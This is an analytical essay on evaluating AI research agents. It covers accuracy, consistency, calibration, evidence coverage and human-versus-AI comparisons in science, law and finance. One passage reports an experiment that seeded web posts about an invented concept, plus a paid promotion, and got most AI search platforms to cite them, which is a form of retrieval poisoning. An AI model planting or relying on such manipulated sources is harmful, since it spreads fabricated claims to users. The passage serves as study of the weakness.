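Some claims in a research report are easy to check, such as a total or a percentage that anyone with the numbers can recalculate. A claim that free fares increased bus ridership is much harder to check, because a specialist can carefully study the arguments for and against it and still reach the wrong conclusion. For claims like that, nobody has a reliable way to show that an AI system is more accurate than its best human graders.

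### Forecasts

Forecasts avoid the problem of a weaker grader because later events show who was right. *FutureEval*, a series of contests run by the forecasting site Metaculus, treats forecasting as a test of three skills that a good research report also needs: finding information, modeling the world and judging under uncertainty.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The p-value for the summer result was 0.935, meaning that if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This is a statistical tie, though it doesn't prove that the teams are equal. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

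The two teams answered the same questions in the same season. This avoids an objection to another comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts in the Institute's comparison all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving.

A tie for forecasting bots may not extend to research agents. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested three research agents on 142 questions that resolved in May 2026. A system designed for forecasting beat all three with far fewer searches. One of the three used the same underlying model as the forecasting system, GPT-5.4, so the difference came at least partly from how the systems worked. The test measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and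 o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Most claims in a research report aren't forecasts, though, and a correct forecast doesn't show why the event happened. An agent might correctly predict that Eastmere's ridership will keep rising while wrongly believing that free fares are the reason.

### Why one good answer isn't enough

A system can answer correctly almost every time and still be unreliable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as counting mugs in a picture (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). They wrote four similar versions of each task, such as one with different objects, and ran each version six times. From those runs, they estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each version four times.

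The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. The stricter measure drops quickly. Suppose a model gives 23 correct answers in the 24 runs of one task. Its ordinary accuracy is 96%. But if it got one version right five times out of six, the chance that four of those six runs, picked at random, are all correct is

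C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Its score for the whole task is therefore 33%. This also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when consistency counted.

Across the 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs. Running an agent again won't reveal that kind of error. The other half came from questions that a model got right in some runs and wrong in others. For those, a second run has some chance of producing a different answer, and the reader would then know that at least one of the answers is wrong.

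These figures exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had failed. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, which matters less for a report based on text. The test also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models, because people's 90.8% score on the original questions came only from single attempts.

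A conclusion that depends on several claims can be less reliable than any one of them. If it needs eight claims to be true, each has a 97% chance, and their errors are independent, the chance that all eight are true is 0.97⁸, or about 78%. Errors in one report often aren't independent, so the real chance may be higher, but a reader can't work it out from average accuracy alone.

### What stated confidence would have to show

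If a report can't be right about everything, it could at least mark its doubtful claims. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the claims are true. Of all the claims marked 80%, for example, 80% should turn out to be true:

P(true | stated confidence = p) = p

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort claims into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is

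ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of claims in group b and N is the total. Zero is a perfect score.

Confidence ratings are useful only if they are higher for true claims than for false ones, and a system can get a perfect calibration score without meeting that condition. If Kosmos had marked every statement in its audit "79.4% certain", its calibration error would have been zero, but that figure would have been about 21 points too high for interpretations and 6 points too low for data analysis.

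To rely on a report's stated confidence, a reader would need to know how often claims at each level of confidence proved true in the same system's earlier reports on similar questions. Conclusions would have to be counted separately from simple facts, and phrases such as "very likely" would need a fixed numerical meaning. The people compiling this record would have to judge whether the claims were true, not just whether a source supported them.

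Such records are hard to produce for long reports. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) argues that the usual calibration methods are largely unworkable for open-ended reports because there are no definitive answers to compare them with. Researchers therefore tend to work with short answers. *DualStake* (2026), for example, asks an agent for its confidence after each search and again after the final answer.

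A model can be well calibrated on one set of short questions and poorly calibrated on another. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), a small model prompted the same way had a calibration error of 0.046 on trivia questions and 0.386 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The paper leaves the harder case of claims that depend on one another for future work.

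Cautious wording isn't enough to justify trusting a report's claims. When Anthropic's models failed a question in *Humanity's First Exam*, their answers expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. These figures don't show that Anthropic's models were better calibrated, because Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how often the models hedged when they were right. If a model hedges equally often on true and false claims, its hedging doesn't help the reader tell them apart. People aren't reliable judges of their own accuracy either. The students in the *DeepFact* study reported high confidence but got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right.

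### From short questions to long reports

Success on short questions is good evidence that a system can do similar calculations and look up similar facts inside a report. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the work, because whoever writes a test question has already decided what to ask and what counts as an answer. Chandra and colleagues make this point about physics, where a researcher has to build a theory, ask a worthwhile question about it and turn that question into a calculation before solving anything. In Evans's example, somebody had to decide what "adoption" meant before looking up a number.

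Some of the mistakes in the physics test resemble mistakes in reports. Two weaker agents, based on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found a relevant paper but applied its formulas, which were correct for five dimensions, to a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a published paper even though the problem specified different data. It didn't make that mistake when it had no web access.

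Tools for checking short facts also do poorly on reports. Huang and colleagues tried four of these tools on the claims in *DeepFact*, and the tools scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. Roughly three in five of the claims were supported, so approving every claim would have worked about as well. A checker that used the same model but examined whole documents scored 83.4%.

Complete professional tasks are a more direct test. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) gave three agents 70 such tasks and had subject experts grade the results. Claude Opus 4.6 with web search had the highest automatic rejection rate, 41.4%, often because its answers scored zero for data integrity. Anthropic has since released several better models, so this result is weak evidence of current failure rates. But one serious error can make a whole report unusable, so the failure rate per report can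 be far higher than the error rate per claim.

An agent's report can also be more accurate than its test answers. Test designers often choose hard questions, while an agent chooses most of the claims in its report, and many of them are easy to get right. An agent that fails a third of a difficult test might still write a report in which nearly every claim is true.

A report can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose an agent accurately reports that Eastmere ended bus fares, that boardings on six routes rose by 23% over the next year, that passengers like the scheme, and that two other towns saw similar increases. But it leaves out that Eastmere also added evening buses, and that free fares made no difference in three other towns. Readers will probably conclude that free fares raise ridership by about a quarter, although the agent never wrote that.

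## Whether the report found the evidence that matters

A reader could check every sentence of that Eastmere report without learning what it left out. The report has low coverage, meaning it found and used too small a share of the relevant evidence. Coverage is harder to measure than accuracy because somebody has to know what evidence is relevant.

Systematic reviewers come closest to knowing, since they sort a fixed pile of records. Suppose a database search on free bus fares returns 1,000 records, 20 of which are relevant studies, and a reviewer sorts them like this:

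| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Rejected | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of relevant records the reviewer kept, here 15/20 or 75%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records the reviewer rejected, 931/980 or 95%. Precision is the share of kept records that are relevant, 15/64 or 23%. A reviewer who rejected all 1,000 records would have a specificity of 100% and be right about 98% of them, but have no evidence to write about.

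The reviewer's sensitivity isn't the coverage of the finished report. If 25 relevant studies exist, the search has already missed 5. If the author then discusses only 12 of the 15 studies the reviewer kept,

coverage = 20/25 × 15/20 × 12/15 = 12/25 = 48%

No single step lost more than a quarter of the studies, but together they lost more than half.

### Why a long list of sources proves little

The number of sources in a report doesn't measure coverage, because it leaves out how many relevant sources exist. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots for individual studies on questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews. They tested the chatbots in ordinary chat with web search, not in the research modes. They then compared the answers with the studies that Cochrane's reviewers had included.

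| | Studies cited per answer | Share of Cochrane's studies found | Share of cited studies that Cochrane included |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 15.8 | 63.1% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 37.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 17.3% | 69.0% |

ChatGPT cited only 28% more studies than Claude but found 70% more of Cochrane's studies. Gemini had the highest precision but missed the most of Cochrane's studies, so a reader who checked whether the cited studies were relevant would have preferred Gemini.

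Counting searches is no better, because different searches can return the same articles. In *MetaSyn*, a test of automated meta-analysis, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) found that one agent's 13 searches returned 260 results on average, but only about 48 different articles.

Omissions are hard to catch because there is no sentence to check, and AI checkers often miss them too. Comparing the lists from two AI systems helps less than one might hope because they tend to find the same studies. Across all its answers, Claude cited 236 of the 442 studies in the Cochrane reviews, and ChatGPT cited 212 of those 236. If the two had searched independently, this overlap would suggest that ChatGPT finds about 90% of the relevant studies, but it found only 303 of the 442, or 69%.

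The estimate is too high because the chatbots tend to find the same studies, especially large ones. Liu, Jin and colleagues found that doubling a study's sample size raised the odds that at least one answer would cite it by 50%. A total of 114 studies appeared in none of the 720 answers.

Authors have trouble measuring their own coverage too. The search in the literature review *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) found 145 of 146 eligible studies its authors already knew about. They acknowledge that this isn't an independent estimate, because they had developed the search terms using studies they knew they had missed. They also rechecked 50 randomly chosen records they hadn't selected and found none eligible, but with a sample that small, up to about 6% of the unselected records could still be eligible.

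### otto-SR and the Cochrane reviews

The strongest results for AI come from otto-SR, a system that screens studies and extracts their data for systematic reviews. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compared it with graduate-level researchers:

| | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |

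The screening test used 32,357 records from five reviews, and the extraction test used 4,495 data points from seven. Out of 100 relevant studies, otto-SR would miss about 3 and the human reviewers about 18. Each would wrongly keep about 2% of the irrelevant records.

The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's database, starting from 146,276 records. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. In the new analyses, the results of two reviews became statistically significant and those of a third lost significance. According to a May 2026 conference abstract by Cao, the work took two days, and traditional methods would have taken an estimated 12 work-years.

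**The developers ran the study.** UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* describes the system as an unreleased tool and says Christian Cao, a medical student in Toronto, leads the project. Developers have an interest in good results, and they choose the prompts and the test reviews. Knowledgespeak reports that Cochrane has pointed out that many evaluations of such tools rely on studies by their developers. Cochrane is therefore testing two other tools itself and planned to have results in late 2026.

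Systems other than otto-SR have also shown high sensitivity. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, two models from Google and Meta found at least 90% of the eligible studies in each of five reviews when screening titles and abstracts.

To score the screening test, the team treated the original reviews' decisions after full-text reading as correct. If the original authors had wrongly rejected a study and otto-SR kept it, the team counted this as otto-SR's mistake. The standard for extraction was better because the team first had the original reviews' data checked through blinded adjudication.

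The people compared with otto-SR were not the specialists who wrote the original reviews. Their screening doesn't look unusually poor, since the best human sensitivity in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* was only 77.5%, but their data extraction might have been worse than usual. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* compared two methods inside six ongoing reviews. Extraction by versions of Claude, with a person checking the output, was 91.0% accurate, while people working without AI reached 89.0%. Using AI therefore gave an advantage of 2 points, compared with 13 for otto-SR. The models and the data differed, but a stronger human baseline probably explains part of why the advantage was smaller.

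A report can also miss evidence when the AI extracts data from trials. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that three older models were usually right about the data they extracted but often left out key information.

The human check matters most for the figure of 114. In the screening test, otto-SR wrongly kept 2.1% of the irrelevant records. At that rate, it would have kept about 3,000 irrelevant Cochrane records. People screening alone would have had nearly the same problem. Two people reviewed every discrepancy, and the final analyses used screening and extraction results that two people had verified. The 114 is therefore a result for AI and people working together. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, otto-SR's web page about the first version of the study, nevertheless describes the models as working "autonomously". Checking discrepancies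 can't find a study that both otto-SR and the original authors rejected.

The extra studies were unevenly spread across the reviews. The paper's first version, from June 2025, gave a median of 2 extra studies per review. If the counts haven't changed since, half of the reviews gained at least 38 of the 50 extra studies. Some of the 50 may also have appeared after the original searches ended.

### Half of the dental studies

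ChatGPT's deep research mode did much worse when Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*. In May 2025 they told it to search PubMed, a database of medical papers, for recent articles on AI in dental implantology. Two of them did the same search by hand and selected 23 articles. ChatGPT found 11 of the 23, a sensitivity of 47.8%. It listed 13 articles as included, but the other two don't exist. ChatGPT took 19 minutes, while the two reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

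Bencze and colleagues also report a specificity of 98%, but ChatGPT would have scored 100% by listing no articles. One gets 98% by assuming that ChatGPT rejected 99 of the 101 irrelevant articles from the manual search and wrongly kept 2. But those 2 must be the invented articles, which weren't among the search results.

Even the sensitivity is uncertain, because the paper's topic-by-topic account lists 17 missed articles, while a score of 11 out of 23 implies 12. If all 17 were eligible, the sensitivity would be 11/28, or 39%. The human reviewers scored 100% by definition, because their selection was the standard. The test put a single question to an agent that is now about a year and a half old, so it is weak evidence of how current agents would do.

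Much of the gap between otto-SR's 96.7% and ChatGPT's 47.8% comes from their different tasks. People give otto-SR the records from a database search, and it applies written criteria to every one. Its sensitivity is measured only against the relevant studies in those records. ChatGPT had to run the search itself and decide what to open and when to stop, so studies missed at any step lowered its figure. Guidance that Cochrane helped produce accepts AI search agents for an early sense of the literature, but advises against using them for formal evidence retrieval.

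A fixed protocol can also miss studies, because reviewers can only screen the records they search. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) used agents to repeat a 2021 review of treatments for colorectal cancer. The agents screened 1,784 records from a trial registry and found 22 of the review's 29 trials. The other 7 weren't in the registry. The agents also identified 17 eligible trials that the review hadn't included. If all 17 belong in the review, the agents found 39 of 46 trials and the human reviewers found 29, though some of the 17 may be newer than the review.

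### Studies that an agent finds but leaves out

Better searching would not solve the whole problem, because a model can leave out articles that the search found. Xie and colleagues gave AI systems the questions behind 86 published meta-analyses and a collection of 140,585 articles. The best search method put 91.7% of the right articles among its top 200 results, but the reports that models wrote from those results listed at most 51.2% of the right articles. Two research agents that ran their own searches listed only 27% and 30%, although about three-quarters of the articles they listed were right.

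The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 only the right articles and set no limit on how many it could list. It still listed 48.0% of them, and in eight cases it listed none.

Asking the model to screen the articles before writing didn't fix this. In that design, GPT-5.4 approved only 49.0% of the right articles it had retrieved, a much worse result than otto-SR's. It wrote its own detailed criteria and saw only titles and abstracts, whereas otto-SR also screens full texts. Those differences may explain the gap, but nobody has tested them side by side. A log showing that an agent retrieved a study doesn't prove that the study influenced the report.

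### How much of an expert's report an agent recovers

For most questions no systematic review exists, so researchers compare AI reports with ordinary expert reports. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) breaks 132 expert reports into 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, about 71 per report. Each criterion covers something specific, such as whether a report names a particular cause of labor shortages in small cities. An automated judge checks whether the AI reports meet these criteria.

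OpenAI's research agent scored highest on information recall, at 39.98%, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro agent at 39.09%. They scored 89% and 92% on presentation. Even the agent with the lowest recall, 22.95%, scored 86% on presentation, so a well-organized report gives readers little idea of how much it leaves out.

These agents date from November 2025 or earlier. A recall of 40% also doesn't mean that a human expert would have scored 100%. The source report does well almost by definition, because the criteria came from it, and Li and colleagues regenerated them whenever the source met fewer than 90% of the recall or analysis criteria. They didn't ask a second expert to answer the same questions, and that expert might also have left out many of the 71 points or used different evidence. The agents were also told not to read the source reports, which a real user would want them to find.

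Lists of cited papers have the same weakness as a standard, because two teams of experts wouldn't cite the same papers. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave seven research agents the topics of 72 surveys about language models. The best agent found 20.92% of the papers cited in the surveys. Three newer agents reached at most 25.14%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

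Even a strict standard can be wrong about individual studies. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), which describes an automated meta-analysis system, reports that the system found five of the seven studies in a human meta-analysis. The count rose to six after a closer look at the differences, with help from the human analysis's lead author.

### Combining coverage with citation faithfulness

An agent can cite its sources faithfully and still have the wrong sources. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, therefore uses a measure called trustworthy coverage, which multiplies the two properties:

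trustworthy coverage = (supported claims / cited claims) × (key sources cited / all key sources)

Chaganti tested it on a small model that runs on a laptop. The model wrote short reports on the questions behind 63 research papers, and the works those papers cited counted as the key sources. When the model used sources from its own search, they supported 58% of its cited claims, but it cited only 40% of the key sources, and its trustworthy coverage averaged 0.22. When Chaganti gave it the key sources, they also supported 58% of its cited claims, but trustworthy coverage rose to 0.33.

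Citation faithfulness did not indicate which reports had the better evidence. When the model saw only 400 characters of each source, the reports with worse evidence even did better on faithfulness, by 45% to 37%.

Multiplying faithfulness by coverage can give very different reports the same score. A report with 90% faithfulness and 30% coverage and one with 30% faithfulness and 90% coverage both score 0.27, but only the first has mostly supported claims. The measure also counts every key source equally, so missing a minor commentary lowers the score as much as missing the largest trial.

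### What web search leaves out and lets in

Many journals and databases charge for access. In The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, the librarian Margaret Foster warns that AI gives users a "false sense that everything has been searched". In the chatbot study, open access had no significant effect on whether a chatbot cited a study, once Liu, Jin and colleagues had allowed for the cited study's size, age and citations. But a chatbot can find a paywalled trial through its free abstract and cite it without reading the rest.

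Language could be an advantage for AI. Foster describes students who want to study acupuncture for nausea caused by chemotherapy but can't use the large body of research from China. A model can read that research if its search returns it, but the search might miss it. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* that Chinese and English AI search platforms draw on largely separate sets of websites.

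Some evidence isn't on the web in any language. If Eastmere's passenger counters were faulty, an engineer at the bus depot might know, and a journalist could find out with one phone call. A historian might find the original ridership sheets in the town archive. An agent that only reads web pages can't do either. *DeepResearch Bench II* doesn't measure this disadvantage, because its experts kept only recall criteria that rely on public information.

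Coverage can also be lopsided. Suppose 20 studies favor free fares and 10 don't, and an agent finds 18 of the first group and 2 of the second. Its coverage is 67%, but its readers will see nine studies in favor for every one that isn't, when the real ratio is two to one. A single coverage figure won't show this distortion. Human authors cause the same problem when they search mainly for support.

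Searching the open web can also return material that a journal database would exclude. Liu, Hong and colleagues collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search platforms, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's. They then examined 22 publishing sites connected to sources the platforms often cited, and found that 15 had only low or medium barriers to a new user opening an account and posting.

To see whether this mattered, the researchers invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and posted articles about it. Within seven days, 8 of the 10 platforms had cited the articles. One article on a site that a platform favored outweighed over 20 posts on less favored sites. The researchers also paid a marketing service $14 to promote another invented topic. The service published 13 posts, and one platform cited its material within an hour.

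Search results about an invented concept are easy to manipulate because no real sources compete with the planted ones, so the experiment doesn't show that a few posts could change what an agent writes about a well-studied drug. The result is more worrying for questions about small companies, new products or minor towns, where an agent may find only a handful of pages. The experiment tested ordinary AI search, and a research agent that reads more pages might notice that they all repeat the same claim.

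The layout of a page can also affect how many times an answer cites it. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) took pairs of web pages that supported the same fact and rewrote one page in each pair, either as continuous prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received an average of half a citation more per answer. In one example about passport rules, a page received no citations as prose and three or four when structured. The effect on whether a page was cited at all was too uncertain to establish, so layout may affect how often a source is cited more than whether it is cited.

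### Nine trials out of ten

Suppose ten trials have tested whether a drug prevents falls in older people. These figures are invented:

| | Patients who fell, with drug | Patients who fell, without drug |
|---|---|---|
| Nine small trials | 90 of 450 (20%) | 117 of 450 (26%) |
| One large trial | 1,053 of 4,050 (26%) | 1,053 of 4,050 (26%) |
| All ten trials | 1,143 of 4,500 (25.4%) | 1,170 of 4,500 (26%) |

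An agent finds the nine small trials and reports that, among their 900 patients, those who took the drug were 23% less likely to fall, a statistically significant difference. Every sentence in the report is true, and the original papers it cites support its claims. The agent has found 90% of the trials, but they include only 10% of the patients.

The large trial is available only in Japanese, on a regulator's website that the agent never searched. Adding it shrinks the difference to about 2%, which could easily be due to chance. A doctor who relies on the report may prescribe a drug that probably doesn't work, and checking more of the report's sentences won't reveal the mistake.

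## Human and AI reports on the same questions, compared

A human reviewer might have missed the Japanese trial too. The way to find out whether a human report would have served the doctor better is to give people and AI the same question and compare their reports. Only a few teams have done this. AI did better on short scientific answers and legal questions, while people did better on company research and full literature reviews.

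### Comparisons that AI won

The OpenScholar system answers scientific questions from a collection of 45 million open-access papers. It retrieves relevant passages, drafts an answer, generates feedback on the draft, searches again if the feedback points to a gap, and then checks the citations. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) tested one version with GPT-4o and another with a much smaller model they had trained.

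Twelve PhD students and postdocs wrote 108 questions about their own fields and answered them using ordinary search engines but no language models. They spent an average of 56 minutes on each answer. Sixteen experts then compared the human answers with the AI ones. Twelve of the experts had also written answers, but none judged answers to their own questions. The account of the evaluation doesn't mention hiding who wrote each answer, and the AI answers would often have been recognizable by their length.

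| | Judges preferred AI | Tie | Judges preferred the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |
| OpenScholar with the small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |

The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research* (2026) reports that scientists preferred the small OpenScholar model's answers to the experts' in 51% of comparisons. They preferred the experts' answers in 37%, and the rest were ties. *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

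The AI answers averaged 1,447 and 706 words in the two versions, compared with 424 for the experts, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026). To test whether judges simply liked longer answers, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 answers from the GPT-4o version to about 333 words. Judges preferred the shortened answers or called a tie 75% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the full-length ones, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

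*VLAIR* (2025) is the largest comparison with lawyers. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, collected 200 questions about US law and their reference answers from law firms. Lawyers experienced in legal research had two weeks to answer the questions and could use any tool except generative AI. ChatGPT and three specialist legal products answered the same questions in July 2025. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for half of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and suitability for a client or colleague for 10%.

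The lawyers scored 69%. *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI* (Kahn, 2025) lists scores of 74% for ChatGPT, 76% for Midpage, 77% for Alexi and 78% for Counsel Stack. The AI products scored higher on 150 of the questions, but the lawyers did better on four of the ten question types.

Vals AI also reports that the AI products led by an average of 31 points on questions where they beat the lawyers, and trailed by 9 where they lost. These margins don't fit the overall scores. If AI won three-quarters of the questions by 31 points and lost the rest by 9, the overall gap would be

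0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points

but the actual gap was between 5 and 9. Vals AI must have calculated the margins differently, so they are a poor guide to how much better the AI answers were.

The choice of products may also have favored AI. Companies could withdraw before publication, and at least one large vendor did after taking part, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vals AI also discloses that at least one company it tested is a customer.

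*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared Wikipedia articles on 240 human genes with articles on the same genes written by an AI agent, PaperQA2. Experts graded 375 statements from the two sets without knowing which set each came from. The cited sources supported 86.1% of PaperQA2's cited statements and 71.2% of Wikipedia's. 3.5% of PaperQA2's statements lacked a citation, compared with 13.6% of Wikipedia's.

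Wikipedia was a fairly weak baseline. Its sources failed to support 28.8% of the cited statements, while the average quotation error rate in medical journals is 16.9%. PaperQA2's rate of 13.9% is much closer to the journals' rate, and the studies defined errors differently. The result shows that an agent could cite sources more faithfully than volunteer editors in 2024, but not that it could outperform a specialist's review article.

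### Comparisons that people won

Professional stock analysts fared better. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, April 2026) compared research agents from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity with 100 reports that two financial institutions had already published. The reports covered 25 large US companies over two quarters. The researchers, who work at JPMorganChase, told the agents what each institution's reports usually contained so that the AI reports would have a similar structure.

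GPT-5 graded the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Analysts at the first institution, which the study calls Firm A, averaged 2.84, and the best agent, Google's, averaged 2.31. The analysts' reports were more coherent, and their analysis of the companies was deeper. Google's agent scored slightly higher for stating and justifying its assumptions, 2.00 to 1.91.

The forecasts were much closer. Firm A's financial forecasts had an average error of 17.14%, compared with 17.49% for xAI's Grok. That lead depends on the averaging method, because a plain average of the six financial measures puts Grok ahead, with an error of 17.1% compared with Firm A's 18.3%. The analysts predicted revenue and operating income far better than any agent, but their error on free cash flow was 52%, compared with 10% for Google's agent.

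The analysts' six-month buy and sell recommendations were also less accurate. Firm A's recommendations matched the direction of the stock price 53.3% of the time, while the agents' did so 61.8% to 76.9% of the time. However, a sample of 25 companies from one part of one year is too small to show that agents pick stocks better than analysts.

People had a clearer advantage in full literature reviews. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,000 judgments from experts who compared anonymous drafts on topics they knew well. Excluding ties, even the strongest AI systems beat the human drafts on overall usefulness only 23.0% of the time. OpenScholar with GPT-4o beat human writers 75% of the time, also excluding ties.

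Experts have also outperformed AI on shorter texts. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), ten specialists judged expert-written and AI-written summaries of headache research. The experts' summaries scored highest on every measure, followed by those from Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. When asked to guess which summaries were written by humans, the judges were right 64% of the time.

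In some comparisons, the human side can't lose. *Human researchers are superior to large language models* tested several models on the tasks behind a systematic review of a radioactive drug for prostate cancer. The researchers compared the models' data tables with those in their own earlier review, which they treated as correct. This method can reveal the models' mistakes, but not a mistake that the humans made and a model avoided.

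### The psychiatry tie

One recent study seems to show AI matching people. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, Parkington, Joseph and colleagues (2026) took a systematic review of virtual-reality exercise games as a treatment for depression, divided it into nine tasks, and gave them to a human team and three modes of ChatGPT with GPT-5. The human team took about 176 hours in total, and the deep research mode took 3.6 hours.

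One task was to summarize individual articles in 250 to 500 words. Four researchers read the ten original articles and then scored each of 47 summaries out of 10, without being told who had written them. Deep research averaged 8.06 and the human authors 7.97.

The raters hardly agreed on which summaries were good. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.43. With so little agreement, the 0.09-point gap is no evidence that either side writes better summaries, and only weak evidence that they are equally good. The raters also attributed 81% of the deep research summaries to ChatGPT, so removing the names did little to hide who wrote them.

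The average also leaves out two summaries that the deep research mode never wrote. If each counted as zero, its average would fall to about 6.4. The mode did much worse on some of the other tasks: it extracted only 11% of the required outcomes from the articles and did not complete the appraisal of the evidence. But it found 90% of the target articles when screening full texts, and the researchers found no invented study content in any of the three modes. The summary scores alone make the AI system look much better than it was across the whole review.

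### Why the results differ

The human side ranged from someone working for an hour to professionals who set their own schedule:

| Comparison | Human authors and time | Judges | Authorship hidden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asai and colleagues | PhD students and postdocs, about an hour per answer | 16 experts | Unclear | AI ahead |
| Vals AI | Lawyers, two weeks for 200 questions | Lawyers and law librarians | Yes | AI ahead |
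| Skarlinski and colleagues | Wikipedia editors, no limit | Experts checking single statements | Yes | AI ahead |
| Haque and colleagues | Professional analysts, no set limit | GPT-5 | Unclear | Analysts ahead on quality |
| Parkington and colleagues | Trained reviewers, 18 to 25 hours for the summaries | Four researchers | Yes, but often guessed | No clear difference |

Task length probably explains part of the gap between OpenScholar's 75% and the 23% in *LitReview Arena*. An answer of a few hundred words needs a handful of good sources and a sensible order. Writing a literature review also requires deciding which disputes matter, keeping terms consistent and building an argument across many pages. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the headache summaries were short and the experts still won. GPT-4o was used in that study and in the more successful version of OpenScholar,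 so the age of the model doesn't explain the difference between those two results either.

Analysts can draw on **private information**, such as proprietary data, that a web agent can't access. In the legal study, however, the lawyers had their usual research databases and still did worse than the AI products. Access did affect which AI products did best. The specialist products, many of which search their own legal databases, cited better sources than ChatGPT by an average of 6 points. ChatGPT cited better sources on questions that needed the latest guidance, because it could search the web. Private information helps only when the answer depends on it, for example if only an engineer at the bus depot knew that Eastmere's passenger counters were faulty.

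Judgment mattered in both law and finance. Vals AI found that lawyers had an edge when a question required them to understand context, compare several jurisdictions or use judgment to synthesize information. The stock analysts' largest leads were in coherence and depth. ChatGPT's deep research mode screened full articles well but couldn't complete the appraisal of the evidence, so an agent that is good at finding trials may still be bad at judging which ones to believe.

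**The effort people put in** may be the most important difference for readers. Artificial Lawyer argued that the lawyers would have done much better with a strong incentive and a supervising partner who sent back weak answers. The lawyers' 69% may therefore not apply to the work a client receives when paying for such supervision.

Skarlinski and colleagues tested more motivated people in a separate quiz on obscure findings in biology papers. The participants had PhDs or were in PhD programs, and they had about a week and earned $3 to $12 per question, depending on performance. They answered 67.7% of the questions correctly, and PaperQA2 answered 66.0% correctly. PaperQA2 declined to answer 21.9%, so it got about 12% wrong. The published averages imply that people left about 8% unanswered and got 24% wrong. PaperQA2 therefore gave about half as many wrong answers but left more than twice as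 many questions unanswered. Which is better depends on whether the reader would rather have a wrong answer or none.

**Most of these studies used old models.** OpenScholar used GPT-4o, the financial agents used 2025 models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the psychiatry team ran ChatGPT in October 2025. A newer model would probably also beat people at the tasks where an old one did, and it might now win where an old one lost. None of these comparisons tested a research agent released in the second half of 2026.

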